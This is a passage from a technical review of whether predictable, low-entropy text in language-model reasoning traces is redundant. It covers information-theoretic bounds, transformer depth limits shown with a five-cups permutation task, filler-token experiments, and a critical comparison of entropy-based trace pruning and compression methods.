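$$I(S_j; A \mid \bar S_j) = H(S_j \mid \bar S_j) - H(S_j \mid \bar S_j, A) \le H(S_j \mid \bar S_j)$$

$$H(S_j \mid \bar S_j) = H(S_j \mid S_{<j}, S_{>j}) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$$

The first line drops a term that can't be negative. The second line holds because knowing more can't raise entropy on average. A second theorem shows that the joint information several steps carry about the answer, given the remaining steps, is at most the sum of their step entropies.

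Even a low limit per token can add up to a high limit over a long trace. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an answer contains at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. If half the tokens in a 14,000-token trace have an entropy of 0.01 nats each, their total is 70 nats, about ten times what is needed to specify the answer. The limit prevents the confident half from specifying the whole answer only if its average entropy is below about 0.001 nats per token. Many tokens may be that certain, but the strictest threshold in Ko and colleagues' measurements was 0.008.

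Li, Zhong and colleagues propose dividing step entropy by the number of tokens, because ranking steps by the sum tends to remove short ones first. The bound doesn't cover this average. A 100-token step averaging 0.01 nats per token can carry up to 1 nat, while a 5-token step averaging 0.04 can carry only 0.2. Ranking by the average would still remove the longer step first.

### What the later steps already contain

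The left side of the bound measures what a step adds to a finished trace, with all the later steps in place. In the earlier example about pens, the model writes "17 × 24 = 408" and then "408 − 18 = 390". A reader can get 408 from the second line, so the first line adds nothing, whatever its entropy. But the model got the 408 in the second line from the first. Without the first line, it would have had to work out 17 × 24 while writing the second.

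In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let four reasoning models complete their traces on MATH-500 and AIME problems, then shuffled the sentences and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. A model couldn't have derived those solutions in random order, but once the text exists, it only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Li, Zhong and colleagues also started from finished traces in the deletion experiments based on their bound.

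The two sides of the proof's second line differ by exactly $I(S_j; S_{>j} \mid S_{<j})$, the information a step shares with the text after it, given the text before it. This term measures what the step contributes to later steps, but it can't exceed the step's entropy either. By Shannon's measure, a fully predictable step therefore contributes nothing to later steps, because an ideal reader could fill it in.

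### One trace is not the average

Researchers usually estimate step entropy from a single trace, which gives the right value on average but can be far off for any one trace. Suppose a model starts a step with "The" 99% of the time and with "Wait" 1% of the time. After "The", the rest of the step is certain. After "Wait", the model chooses evenly among 1,000 continuations. The step entropy is 0.056 + 0.01 × 6.9, or 0.125 nats. The estimate from a trace that follows the common path is 0.056 nats, less than half the true value, while the estimate from the rare path is almost 7.

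Mutual information is also an average, so a whole step, like a single token, can matter more than its mutual information indicates. A checking step that finds an error in one trace out of 1,000 has an entropy of only about 0.008 nats, but removing it would leave the error in that trace uncorrected.

### Five cups

These objections do not apply when the entropy is exactly zero. The argument against skipping such steps is then about computation. For example, in a simple puzzle, five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The question lists swaps of positions and asks for the final order, and the trace gives the order after each swap.

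| Swap positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 2 and 4 | E B D C A |

Each line follows from the line before it and the next swap, so a model that makes no mistakes would write every token with zero entropy. The theorem for several steps then applies to the whole trace, so given the question, the trace contains no information about the answer. The objection about later steps doesn't apply, because the set already includes every step.

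By Shannon's definition, a fully predictable step carries no information. The list of swaps fixes the final order, so a reader with unlimited time could work it out from the question alone. But a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Computer scientists think that a transformer of fixed size can't work out the final order in one forward pass for arbitrarily long lists.

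### Why one forward pass isn't enough

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. At each position, a layer uses results that the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. A model with 60 layers can therefore build one result on another about 60 times in one pass. A longer list of swaps adds more positions, which the model processes in parallel, but no more layers.

Complexity theory makes this limit precise by comparing the network to a circuit of simple logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows at most polynomially. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. As Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, earlier work showed that a transformer answering immediately can solve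 only problems in TC0.

The class NC1 allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, using gates with two inputs. The cups problem is in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighboring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For 1,024 swaps, that takes ten rounds. It is also one of the hardest problems in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that a constant-depth circuit can rewrite any NC1 problem as a list of rearrangements of five objects. If TC0 circuits could track the cups for lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ, which most researchers believe.

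The assumption is unnecessary if the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that one pass is then limited to AC0, the class without majority gates. For long enough inputs, AC0 circuits are known to be unable to track the cups, but they also can't determine whether a coin has been turned over an even or odd number of times, so this version rules out much easier problems too.

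Five is the smallest number of cups for which the argument works. With a coin, only the number of turns matters, and a TC0 circuit can count them. With four cups, the order of the swaps matters, but the rearrangements can be broken down into a few layers within which order doesn't matter, and a constant-depth circuit can process these layers one at a time. The rearrangements of five cups can't be broken down this way.

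### How writing a token adds depth

When the model writes a token, a result from the top layer becomes an input to the bottom layer in the next pass. Li, Liu and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. They prove that a trace of $T$ tokens is enough to simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. In each pass, the model looks up the values of one gate's inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it as a token.

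Merrill and Sabharwal show that the benefit depends on how fast the trace grows with the input. If it grows only logarithmically, it adds little power. If it grows linearly, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including a cup tracker with 120 possible orders. If it grows polynomially, a transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results concern idealized networks with the right weights and don't guarantee that training will find those weights.

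Experiments on small transformers closely match the theory. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained models to combine rearrangements of five objects, accuracy without a trace was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. They also gave a model all the intermediate results as training labels without letting it write them down. It still couldn't do the task well, so the trace does more than provide extra information during training.

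He, Fan and colleagues used the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Four-layer models that wrote down the running result were always right, on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the finished trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to track the result without writing it down could follow about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

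The same test on large models is less informative. Asked to track an object through four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with its trace and at most 3% with filler instead. Its depth can't explain that failure, since the two-layer transformer managed eight steps. Qwen3-32B did just as badly without a trace on two easier sets of rearrangements, which constant-depth circuits can handle. It evidently hadn't learned to do the task in one pass, but these results don't show that it couldn't learn to.

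### Information a limited reader can use

The cups trace contains no Shannon information, yet a transformer needs it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that removes the apparent contradiction. Instead of assuming a perfect predictor, they choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to run. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the average surprisal under the best of them:

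$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which $X$ lowers this uncertainty. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible predictor, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information again. There is also a conditional version, which *Data Checklist* (2024) describes. For a question $X$, a trace $Z$ and an answer $Y$, it is

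$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

For a long, random list of swaps, the number of swaps narrows the 120 possible orders to 60. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited to single forward passes, and one pass can do no better than guess among those 60, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is ln 60, or 4.1 nats. With the trace, the model can copy the last line, so the uncertainty is zero. The trace therefore provides 4.1 nats of usable information and no Shannon information.

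In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase the information it contains about something else, but it can increase the information a reader is able to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle, it contains everything the original does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Decryption creates usable information for a reader who couldn't do it themselves. A predictable step in a calculation also creates usable information, on a smaller scale.

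*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero learned superhuman play from the rules alone, so by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing. The paper's own measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure a reader with limited computing power can learn from data. It measures what a model gains from training data, so it doesn't directly give the value of a step in a trace.

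In practice, one can measure how a step changes the model's uncertainty about the answer instead of how predictable the step is. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, had Qwen3-8B read solutions written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, and calculated its entropy over the answer tokens after each step. This entropy fell steadily in correct solutions, but fell less, stayed flat or rose in incorrect ones. Guo defines the quantity with Shannon's formula, under which the cups trace would score zero. But because the estimate comes from a real model with limited computation, the measured entropy could still fall as that trace went on.

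Guo's measure differs somewhat from usable information because it uses entropy rather than the probability of the correct answer. A step can lower the entropy by making a wrong answer more probable. When Guo tracked the probability of the correct answer instead, it didn't consistently separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### Intermediate results as stored variables

If predictable values matter because later steps use them, changing a value should change what follows, and removing the words around it should do little harm. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested both predictions in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply multi-digit numbers and to find the largest-sum path through a grid. The model was almost perfect with a trace, but without one its accuracy began to drop at three-digit multiplication and it failed completely on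 larger numbers.

The researchers then removed everything except numbers and symbols from the multiplication traces and trained the model on what was left. Accuracy stayed about the same and was sometimes higher, so the trained model didn't need the words that made the traces readable for people. This is a favorable case for removing words, since the model used one fixed procedure and had learned the shorter format. A model facing an unfamiliar problem also has to decide what to calculate, and words may help with that.

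To test whether the model used the values it had written, they replaced one number in a trace and let the model continue. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 during the calculation of 8,493 × 7, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry implies. But when multiplying by 1, the model often copied the other number and ignored the altered digit. Some written values are therefore unnecessary because the model has a shortcut.

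Storing each result seems to matter more than the form it is stored in. Zhu, Wang and Sui also replaced the digits of each result with a single vector that the model passed to its next step. This barely affected multiplication, but it lowered accuracy by 9% on one size of grid problem, where the numbers were larger. They also merged neighboring grid results so that each step required up to three operations. This worked for one- and two-digit values, but accuracy fell almost to zero on larger ones. The model could skip writing some results only if it could do the extra work in one pass.

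### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens are a more extreme test of predictable text. A row of dots between the question and the answer is completely predictable and contains no intermediate results, so any benefit must come from the extra computation the network can do in its internal layers at those positions.

Even fully predictable tokens can help a model compute an answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three items that add up to zero, ignoring multiples of ten. With a row of dots before the answer, the model got every question right. Without the dots, it did much worse on longer lists, even after five times as much training. The dots help because they let the model work in parallel. It can add up a different pair of items at each dot,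 then use the next layer to look for a third item that brings the total to zero.

The model learned to use the dots only after training on traces that split the problem into independent sums. It didn't learn to use them from traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Commercial models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better on ordinary benchmarks with filler than without it.

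Newer models can use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models on short problems that the models had to answer without written reasoning.

| Task | Model | No filler (%) | Filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recalled fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
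| Sum of two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Last letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Last letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

The researchers could read intermediate values from the models' internal states at the filler positions. To check whether the models used these values, they inserted the states from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed DeepSeek V3's answer 35% of the time, but only 6% of the answers became the one the inserted value implied.

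Filler can also help without such computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the filler. For Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting variables in code, but none helped with arithmetic of five to seven steps. In one multiplication test, the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, so it couldn't have come from computation on the problem at those positions.

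Filler can't replace steps that depend on one another. A filler dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so writing one doesn't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this holds for different types of attention and network widths, except that the class is AC0 instead of TC0 if precision is constant.

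Brauer and colleagues found the same limit inside DeepSeek V3. When the model solved equations with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

### Which predictable tokens the argument protects

The argument from depth applies to tokens that record a computed result, such as "E C D B A" in the cups trace or "408" in the pen example. These tokens are predictable only because the model has just done the calculation, and later steps can use the result without repeating the calculation.

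Some predictable tokens, such as those in stock phrases, pass no result to the next step. The "on" in "Wait, hold on" would be the same if every number in the problem were different, and so would most word endings. Entropy can't separate these tokens from computed values, because it is close to zero for both. A better test is whether the token would change if the numbers in the question changed.

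Stock phrases might still be useful as filler, since a model can compute at those positions just as it can at a row of dots. Any such benefit is probably small compared with that of the results written in the trace. When He, Fan and colleagues replaced whole traces with filler of the same length, the four reasoning models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500.

Copied text is harder to classify. It changes with the question, but it adds no new result because the model can still read the original. Copying can still help because a transformer processes each token using only the text before it. If the instruction comes after the data, the model first reads the data without knowing what to do with it, and repeating the data lets the model reread it knowing the instruction. Pfau and colleagues tested this with lists that the model could decode only after reading the last token. With the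 list repeated as filler, the model reached 94% accuracy.

Even for computed values, the argument doesn't require the trace to include every one. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study how many tokens a model needs if only limited information can reach each new token. They prove that for three problems, including deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros, the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. In their tests, GPT-5.2's token use also grew roughly in proportion, and accuracy dropped substantially when the token budget was too small. But the models often wrote far more than the minimum, and a trace half as long would still grow in proportion to the input's length.

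In the cups task, an eight-layer model that can follow about 110 steps in one pass could in principle write down the order only once every hundred swaps. He, Fan and colleagues tried skipping fewer steps, training models to write only every second result, every fourth and so on. None of these models did better than guessing. The obstacle was probably the training rather than the network's depth, since a four-layer model could follow about 30 steps when it received every intermediate result during training.

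## Can predictable text be deleted without losing the answer?

One way to test whether predictable text is redundant is to delete it from a trace and see whether the model still answers correctly. Li and colleagues, whose entropy bound is examined in the previous section, deleted whole steps and concluded that most of those generated with high confidence are unnecessary. Later tests confirm that models can still answer correctly after a lot of text is deleted from long traces, but suggest that entropy is a poor guide to which text to delete.

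### Replacing the most confident steps

In Li and colleagues' test, the model writes a complete trace, which the researchers split into steps at blank lines. They rank the steps by total entropy and replace the lowest 80% with a SKIP placeholder. They then give the model the question, followed by the shortened trace and the marker that ends the thinking section, so it has to answer immediately.

The figure of 80% comes from a trial on 50 problems with DeepSeek-R1-7B. When the researchers removed the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy stayed at 74%, the same as with the full trace, until more than 80% of the steps were gone. When they removed steps at random, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When they removed the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and past 40% removal the model did worse than with no thinking text.

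Each of the 50 problems is worth 2 percentage points, so the trial couldn't detect a small loss. It also provides little evidence that the SKIP placeholder helps. With 90% of the steps removed, accuracy was 70% with SKIP and 68% with plain deletion, a difference of one problem.

The researchers then applied the 80% rule to standard benchmarks. The table compares accuracy with the full trace and with the pruned one.

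| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens removed, AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.17 → 88.17 | 63.33 → 56.67 | 35.71 → 35.71 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.37 → 82.16 | 65.52 → 58.62 | 58.62 → 51.72 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.37 → 91.13 | 79.31 → 81.48 | 76.92 → 76.00 | 44.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.35 → 91.75 | 79.13 → 74.07 | 66.67 → 65.52 | 55.1 |

The AIME results are too coarse to support firm conclusions. The 7B model's fall from 63.33% to 56.67% is a difference of two questions out of 30. Qwen3-8B's rise from 79.31% to 81.48% may not be an improvement, since the first figure is 23 out of 29 and the second is 22 out of 27. Some questions seem to have been left out of the scoring, and the model may have solved one fewer with the pruned trace.

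Li and colleagues pruned two large datasets in the same way to make training data, and the results give a better estimate of the loss. Accuracy fell from 63.74% to 62.17% on 40,000 DeepScaleR problems and from 48.39% to 47.31% on 90,000 OpenR1-Math problems. Pruning therefore lowers accuracy slightly, since chance can't explain losses of 1.6 and 1.1 points in samples this large.

How impressive that is depends on how much the trace improved the model's accuracy. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, QwQ-32B scored 93.86% with no thinking text and 94.09% with the full trace, so almost any deletion would look harmless there. On AIME 2024, it scored 62.07% without thinking text. The full trace added 17 points, and pruning lost 5 of them.

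The test also has a weakness. A model could hardly solve 62% of competition problems without any written work, so it was probably working them out in the response after the thinking section. A model with a pruned trace could likewise recalculate some of the deleted steps in its response.

### Steps are not equal amounts of text

Li and colleagues' comparison with random deletion has another problem, which is that they removed the same share of steps in each condition but not the same share of tokens. The 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only about 40% of the tokens, so the other steps were about six times as long on average. As the previous section noted, ranking by total entropy tends to select short steps.

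Random deletion is no more likely to remove short steps than long ones, so removing 80% of steps at random removes about 80% of the tokens, twice as many as the entropy rule removes. To match the entropy rule's 40% of tokens, random deletion would need to remove about 40% of the steps, which is where its accuracy began to fall. The two methods may therefore have performed about equally well when they deleted the same amount of text.

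The comparison with high-entropy deletion is even more uneven, because removing the top 20% of steps by entropy would delete about 60% of the text. A sharp fall in accuracy there doesn't show that uncertain steps matter more per token.

In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio, Scalena and colleagues compared selecting whole sentences by average entropy with selecting them at random, keeping equal amounts of text. They tested six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on three years of AIME questions, a sample of MATH-500, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They kept between 1% and 90% of the tokens in each finished trace, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and allowed at most 64 more tokens, which left little room to recalculate.

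Candussio and colleagues name each rule after the sentences it keeps, while Li and colleagues name it after the steps it removes. "High-entropy" selection in the newer study is therefore the same rule as "low-entropy pruning" in the older one.

The table shows the share of full-trace accuracy each model retained with random sentences, averaged over all budgets, and how many points higher or lower that share was with the entropy rules.

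| Model | AIME 2025: random (%) | Keep most confident | Keep least confident (Li and colleagues' rule) | ZebraLogic: random (%) | Keep most confident | Keep least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | −0.1 | −8.0 | 95.0 | −4.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.2 | +1.1 | −6.4 | 95.1 | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77.7 | −0.1 | −8.2 | 93.6 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91.4 | −12.4 | −5.6 | 97.3 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
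| gpt-oss-20b | 87.2 | −12.9 | −6.0 | 87.6 | −2.6 | −5.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.2 | −2.3 | −8.2 | 88.8 | +1.6 | −2.7 |

On the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, keeping the least confident sentences did 1 to 8 points worse than keeping random ones for all six models. On the other benchmarks, it was usually within 3 points of random selection. Keeping the most confident sentences instead raised the Qwen models' AIME scores by at most 2 points and lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 13 or 14.

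This isn't an exact replication, because Candussio and colleagues divided the text into sentences instead of steps separated by blank lines, left no placeholders and tested none of the DeepSeek models. Their averages also include far smaller token budgets than Li and colleagues used. When they deleted only a little of gpt-oss-20b's text on AIME 2025, all three rules performed about equally well. With at most 30% of the tokens left, however, keeping random sentences retained on average 62% of the model's full-trace accuracy, compared with 45% for the least confident sentences and 29% for the most confident.

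Li and colleagues' finding that 40% of a trace's tokens can be deleted with little loss of accuracy still holds. But their explanation, that the deleted steps were dispensable because they had low entropy, is wrong if random deletion works as well.

### Why random deletion does so little harm

Deleting text lowers accuracy much more when the trace is short. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems in about 215 tokens each, then deleted steps and had it answer again from what was left. Removing 30% of the steps at random lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 76.9%, and removing half lowered it to 66.7%, even though that half contained only a third of the tokens.

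The likely reason is repetition. A 215-token solution usually states each result once, while a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens restates its results, checks them and often gives the answer several times. A random third of those sentences has a good chance of containing the information needed for the answer. Removing only the last step of the GSM8K solutions lowered the score by just 2 points, so the answer's presence in the last line isn't the whole explanation, at least for short traces.

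Lee and Yu also compared deleting steps with rewriting them. Their method scores each step on how similar it is to the one before, how relevant it is to the question, how predictable its wording is and how much it changes the content so far. Deleting the steps that added little content reduced performance by 5.4 points. Having a language model merge such steps into shorter ones reduced it by 0.9 points, with 31% fewer tokens. This shows that a step can add little and still contain something the model needs. However, GPT-2, a small separate model, measured predictability, so the result doesn't directly concern the reasoning model's own confidence.

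### Deleting single tokens

The pattern reverses when researchers delete individual tokens. Li and colleagues removed the lowest-entropy tokens from DeepSeek-R1-14B's traces, wherever they occurred, and accuracy had dropped sharply by the time they had removed 20%. They conclude that scattered deletions break the syntax of important steps, and that pruning should remove whole steps instead.

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, deleted the least predictable tokens instead. They kept the 80% or 60% of thinking tokens with the lowest entropy and had the model finish from the filtered text. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks stayed the same or improved. It fell sharply only when they kept 40% or less. They suggest that the uncertain tokens mostly lead to excessive exploration, and that removing them reduces noise.

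Keeping the lowest 80% deletes every forking token. This is compatible with the evidence that forks steer the reasoning, because the rest of the finished trace shows which choices the model made. If a model hesitates between factoring and the quadratic formula and then factors, the next fifty tokens show the factoring. A reader doesn't need the word that announced the choice, although the model had to make that choice to write those tokens.

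Candussio and colleagues included a comparison with random deletion, which Huang and colleagues did not. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, keeping the most confident tokens preserved 82% of full-trace accuracy on average, compared with 49% for random tokens and 13% for the least confident. The advantage of confident tokens was similar for Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-E4B, but small or absent for the two gpt-oss models. It mostly disappeared on logic puzzles and science questions.

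Candussio and colleagues' results don't support the claim that filtering improves accuracy. When they kept the most confident tokens, accuracy was higher than with the full trace in only 2.5% of the settings, and never by more than sampling error could explain.

### The role of digits

Candussio and colleagues attribute the advantage in mathematics to digits, which tend to have low entropy. A rule that keeps confident tokens therefore keeps most of the numbers, which make up much of the content of a mathematics problem.

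For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the most confident tokens preserved 82% of the accuracy when digits were included, but essentially none without them. The digits alone preserved only about 5%. The model evidently needs both the numbers and some of the predictable text around them to tell what the numbers refer to.

One MATH-500 problem asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. When gpt-oss-20b received the most confident tenth of its trace, a jumble of digits, exponents and plus signs, it answered 27. It answered 729 when it received only the digits, even though "27" appeared in the string several times, and also when it received confident tokens with no digits.

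If a model fails after words are deleted this way, the deleted text may have contained information it needed, or the remaining fragments may be too garbled to read. To tell these causes apart, Candussio and colleagues restored the original activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes at each position.

They first ran the model on the complete trace and saved the activations at every layer. They then gave it the shortened text and overwrote the activations at the remaining positions with the saved ones. The input was the same few tokens as before, but the activations at each one came from processing the original trace up to that point. The table shows how much of the trace was needed to reach 90% of full accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

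| Tokens kept | Text only | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Full trace | 9% |
| Most confident | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Most confident, without digits | Full trace | 70% |
| Least confident | 93% | 78% |

Keeping digits that made up 9% of the trace was enough to preserve the answer, while random tokens had to make up 32%. Confident tokens other than digits did worse than random ones, so low entropy alone gave no advantage. Line breaks and the ends of sentences did worse still, although other researchers have used such positions to identify what a step contains. On ZebraLogic, where the answer depends less on arithmetic, digits did worse than random tokens for every model.

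Candussio and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the trace and not concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule can find. The result for random tokens supports this, because any third of the positions would probably be enough. The result for digits is also consistent with it, because the saved activations at a digit depend on all the text before it and include information that attention has gathered from earlier steps. The digits, which make up 9% of the trace, are therefore enough only after the model has processed the other 91%.

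Some of the digits are probably also part of the answer, since a finished trace usually states it. Repeating the test without those digits would show how much of the recovery comes from the intermediate results.

### Deleting text and never writing it

All these experiments start from a finished trace, so they save no generation time, as Lee and Yu note about their own method. The deleted text also still affects the remaining trace, because the model has already used it to write the later steps, as it used "17 × 24 = 408" in the earlier example about pens.

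To save computation, a model has to learn not to write the predictable text. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to do this in two stages. The model first imitated 70,000 pruned traces, in which SKIP tokens replaced the confident steps. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it received 2 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for skipping a large share of steps. It lost a point if it used more than 100 SKIP tokens or wrote more than 3,500 tokens.

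| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Thinking tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.54 → 79.15 | 44 |
| MATH-500 | 88.17 → 85.00 | 35 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.33 → 57.14 | 57 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.71 → 33.33 | 41 |

The savings are larger than those from deletion on all four benchmarks, but they don't all come from skipping confident steps. The researchers discarded training examples longer than 4,096 tokens, so the model imitated short traces, and the reward penalized length directly. When they rewarded only correct answers and skipping, MATH-500 accuracy fell to 51% and the traces became 10% longer, because the model produced many useless SKIP tokens.

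Huang and colleagues retrained three other models with the step-entropy method and found smaller reductions in length, of 20% to 33%, with accuracy between 1.2 points lower and 0.9 points higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no reward for brevity, already shortened the same models' answers by 8% to 12%.

### TokenSkip

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to leave out individual tokens. It chose which ones using LLMLingua-2, a small network trained on GPT-4's labels of which words in a text are important. LLMLingua-2 tends to keep numbers and equations and to drop connectives such as "so" and "since". *TokenSkip* didn't use the model's confidence to choose tokens, partly because confidence depends too much on a token's position in the sentence.

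The researchers pruned each model's own correct solutions to between 50% and 100% of their length, then fine-tuned the model on the results. The models learned to write in a telegraphic style, such as "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21". On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used 181 tokens instead of 313, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. On the harder MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 1.9 points with 31% fewer tokens and by 8.4 points with 42% fewer. Some of that saving came from the limit on output length, which the researchers lowered in line with the target length.

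*CtrlCoT* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss in a retest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 71.2% to 64.2% with 24% fewer tokens, and to 50.4% with 43% fewer. In one example, the model had to count the integers that satisfy |x − 2| ≤ 5.6. In its compressed trace, which lacked the inequality signs, the model listed the integers from −3 to 7 but counted 10 of them instead of 11.

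Fan and colleagues blame the general-purpose pruner, which can discard numbers and operators. They retrained it on mathematical examples that kept those tokens, and combined it with shorter, rewritten solutions. The full method scored 58.0% with 61% fewer tokens than the original. Without the retrained pruner, the score was 52.0%.

Zhao and colleagues say that TokenSkip loses more than 20 points on long traces, citing this retest and *ConMax* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). But the traces in the retest averaged about 575 tokens, and Hu and colleagues didn't test TokenSkip. The most relevant figures come from Li and colleagues, who report that TokenSkip lost 12.3 points on AIME 2024 while saving 27.5% of tokens. The loss is substantial for a modest saving, but it amounts to about four questions.

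### Opposite rules, similar savings

Other training methods favor confident text. Huang and colleagues' PEAR penalizes uncertainty in the thinking section. A correct answer earns

$$r = \min\left(1,\; s - \max(0,\; \bar H_{\text{think}} - \alpha \bar H_{\text{answer}})\right)$$

where $s$ is the basic reward, $\bar H_{\text{think}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{answer}}$ are the average token entropies before and after the end of thinking, and $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments. Because the penalty depends on an average, a model could in principle reduce it by padding the trace with predictable text. In practice, the traces became 38% to 59% shorter.

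Hu and colleagues' ConMax uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite long traces in shorter form. The reward increases with the probability that a second, fixed model gives the correct answer after reading the rewritten trace, and with the average probability of the trace's own tokens. The researchers then fine-tune other models on the rewritten traces. Without the reward for predictable text, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 51.4%.

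Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, likewise treat confident stretches of a trace as its core and train models to shorten the rest. They compare each token's log-probability with the average for its trace. In one trace, the model's first two uses of "Wait" were more probable than average and led to useful corrections. Two later uses were far less probable, and one started 700 tokens of rechecking a step the model had already confirmed.

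The table lists these methods alongside Li and colleagues' approach. Only the first three rows are directly comparable with each other, because they come from Huang and colleagues' tests.

| Training | Text it discourages | Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None in particular | Qwen3-4B | 8,614 → 7,596 | 81.1 → 83.1 |
| Step entropy | Confident steps | Qwen3-4B | 8,614 → 5,937 | 81.1 → 81.9 |
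| PEAR | Uncertain thinking | Qwen3-4B | 8,614 → 3,498 | 81.1 → 80.5 |
| ConMax | Improbable text | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,603 → 4,906 | 54.2 → 53.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Less confident stretches | Qwen-8B | 6,252 → 1,476 | 61.9 → 62.7 |

The last row probably overstates the method's benefit. Zeng and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off many of its attempts. A model that writes less would be cut off less often, so it could score higher even if its reasoning were no better.

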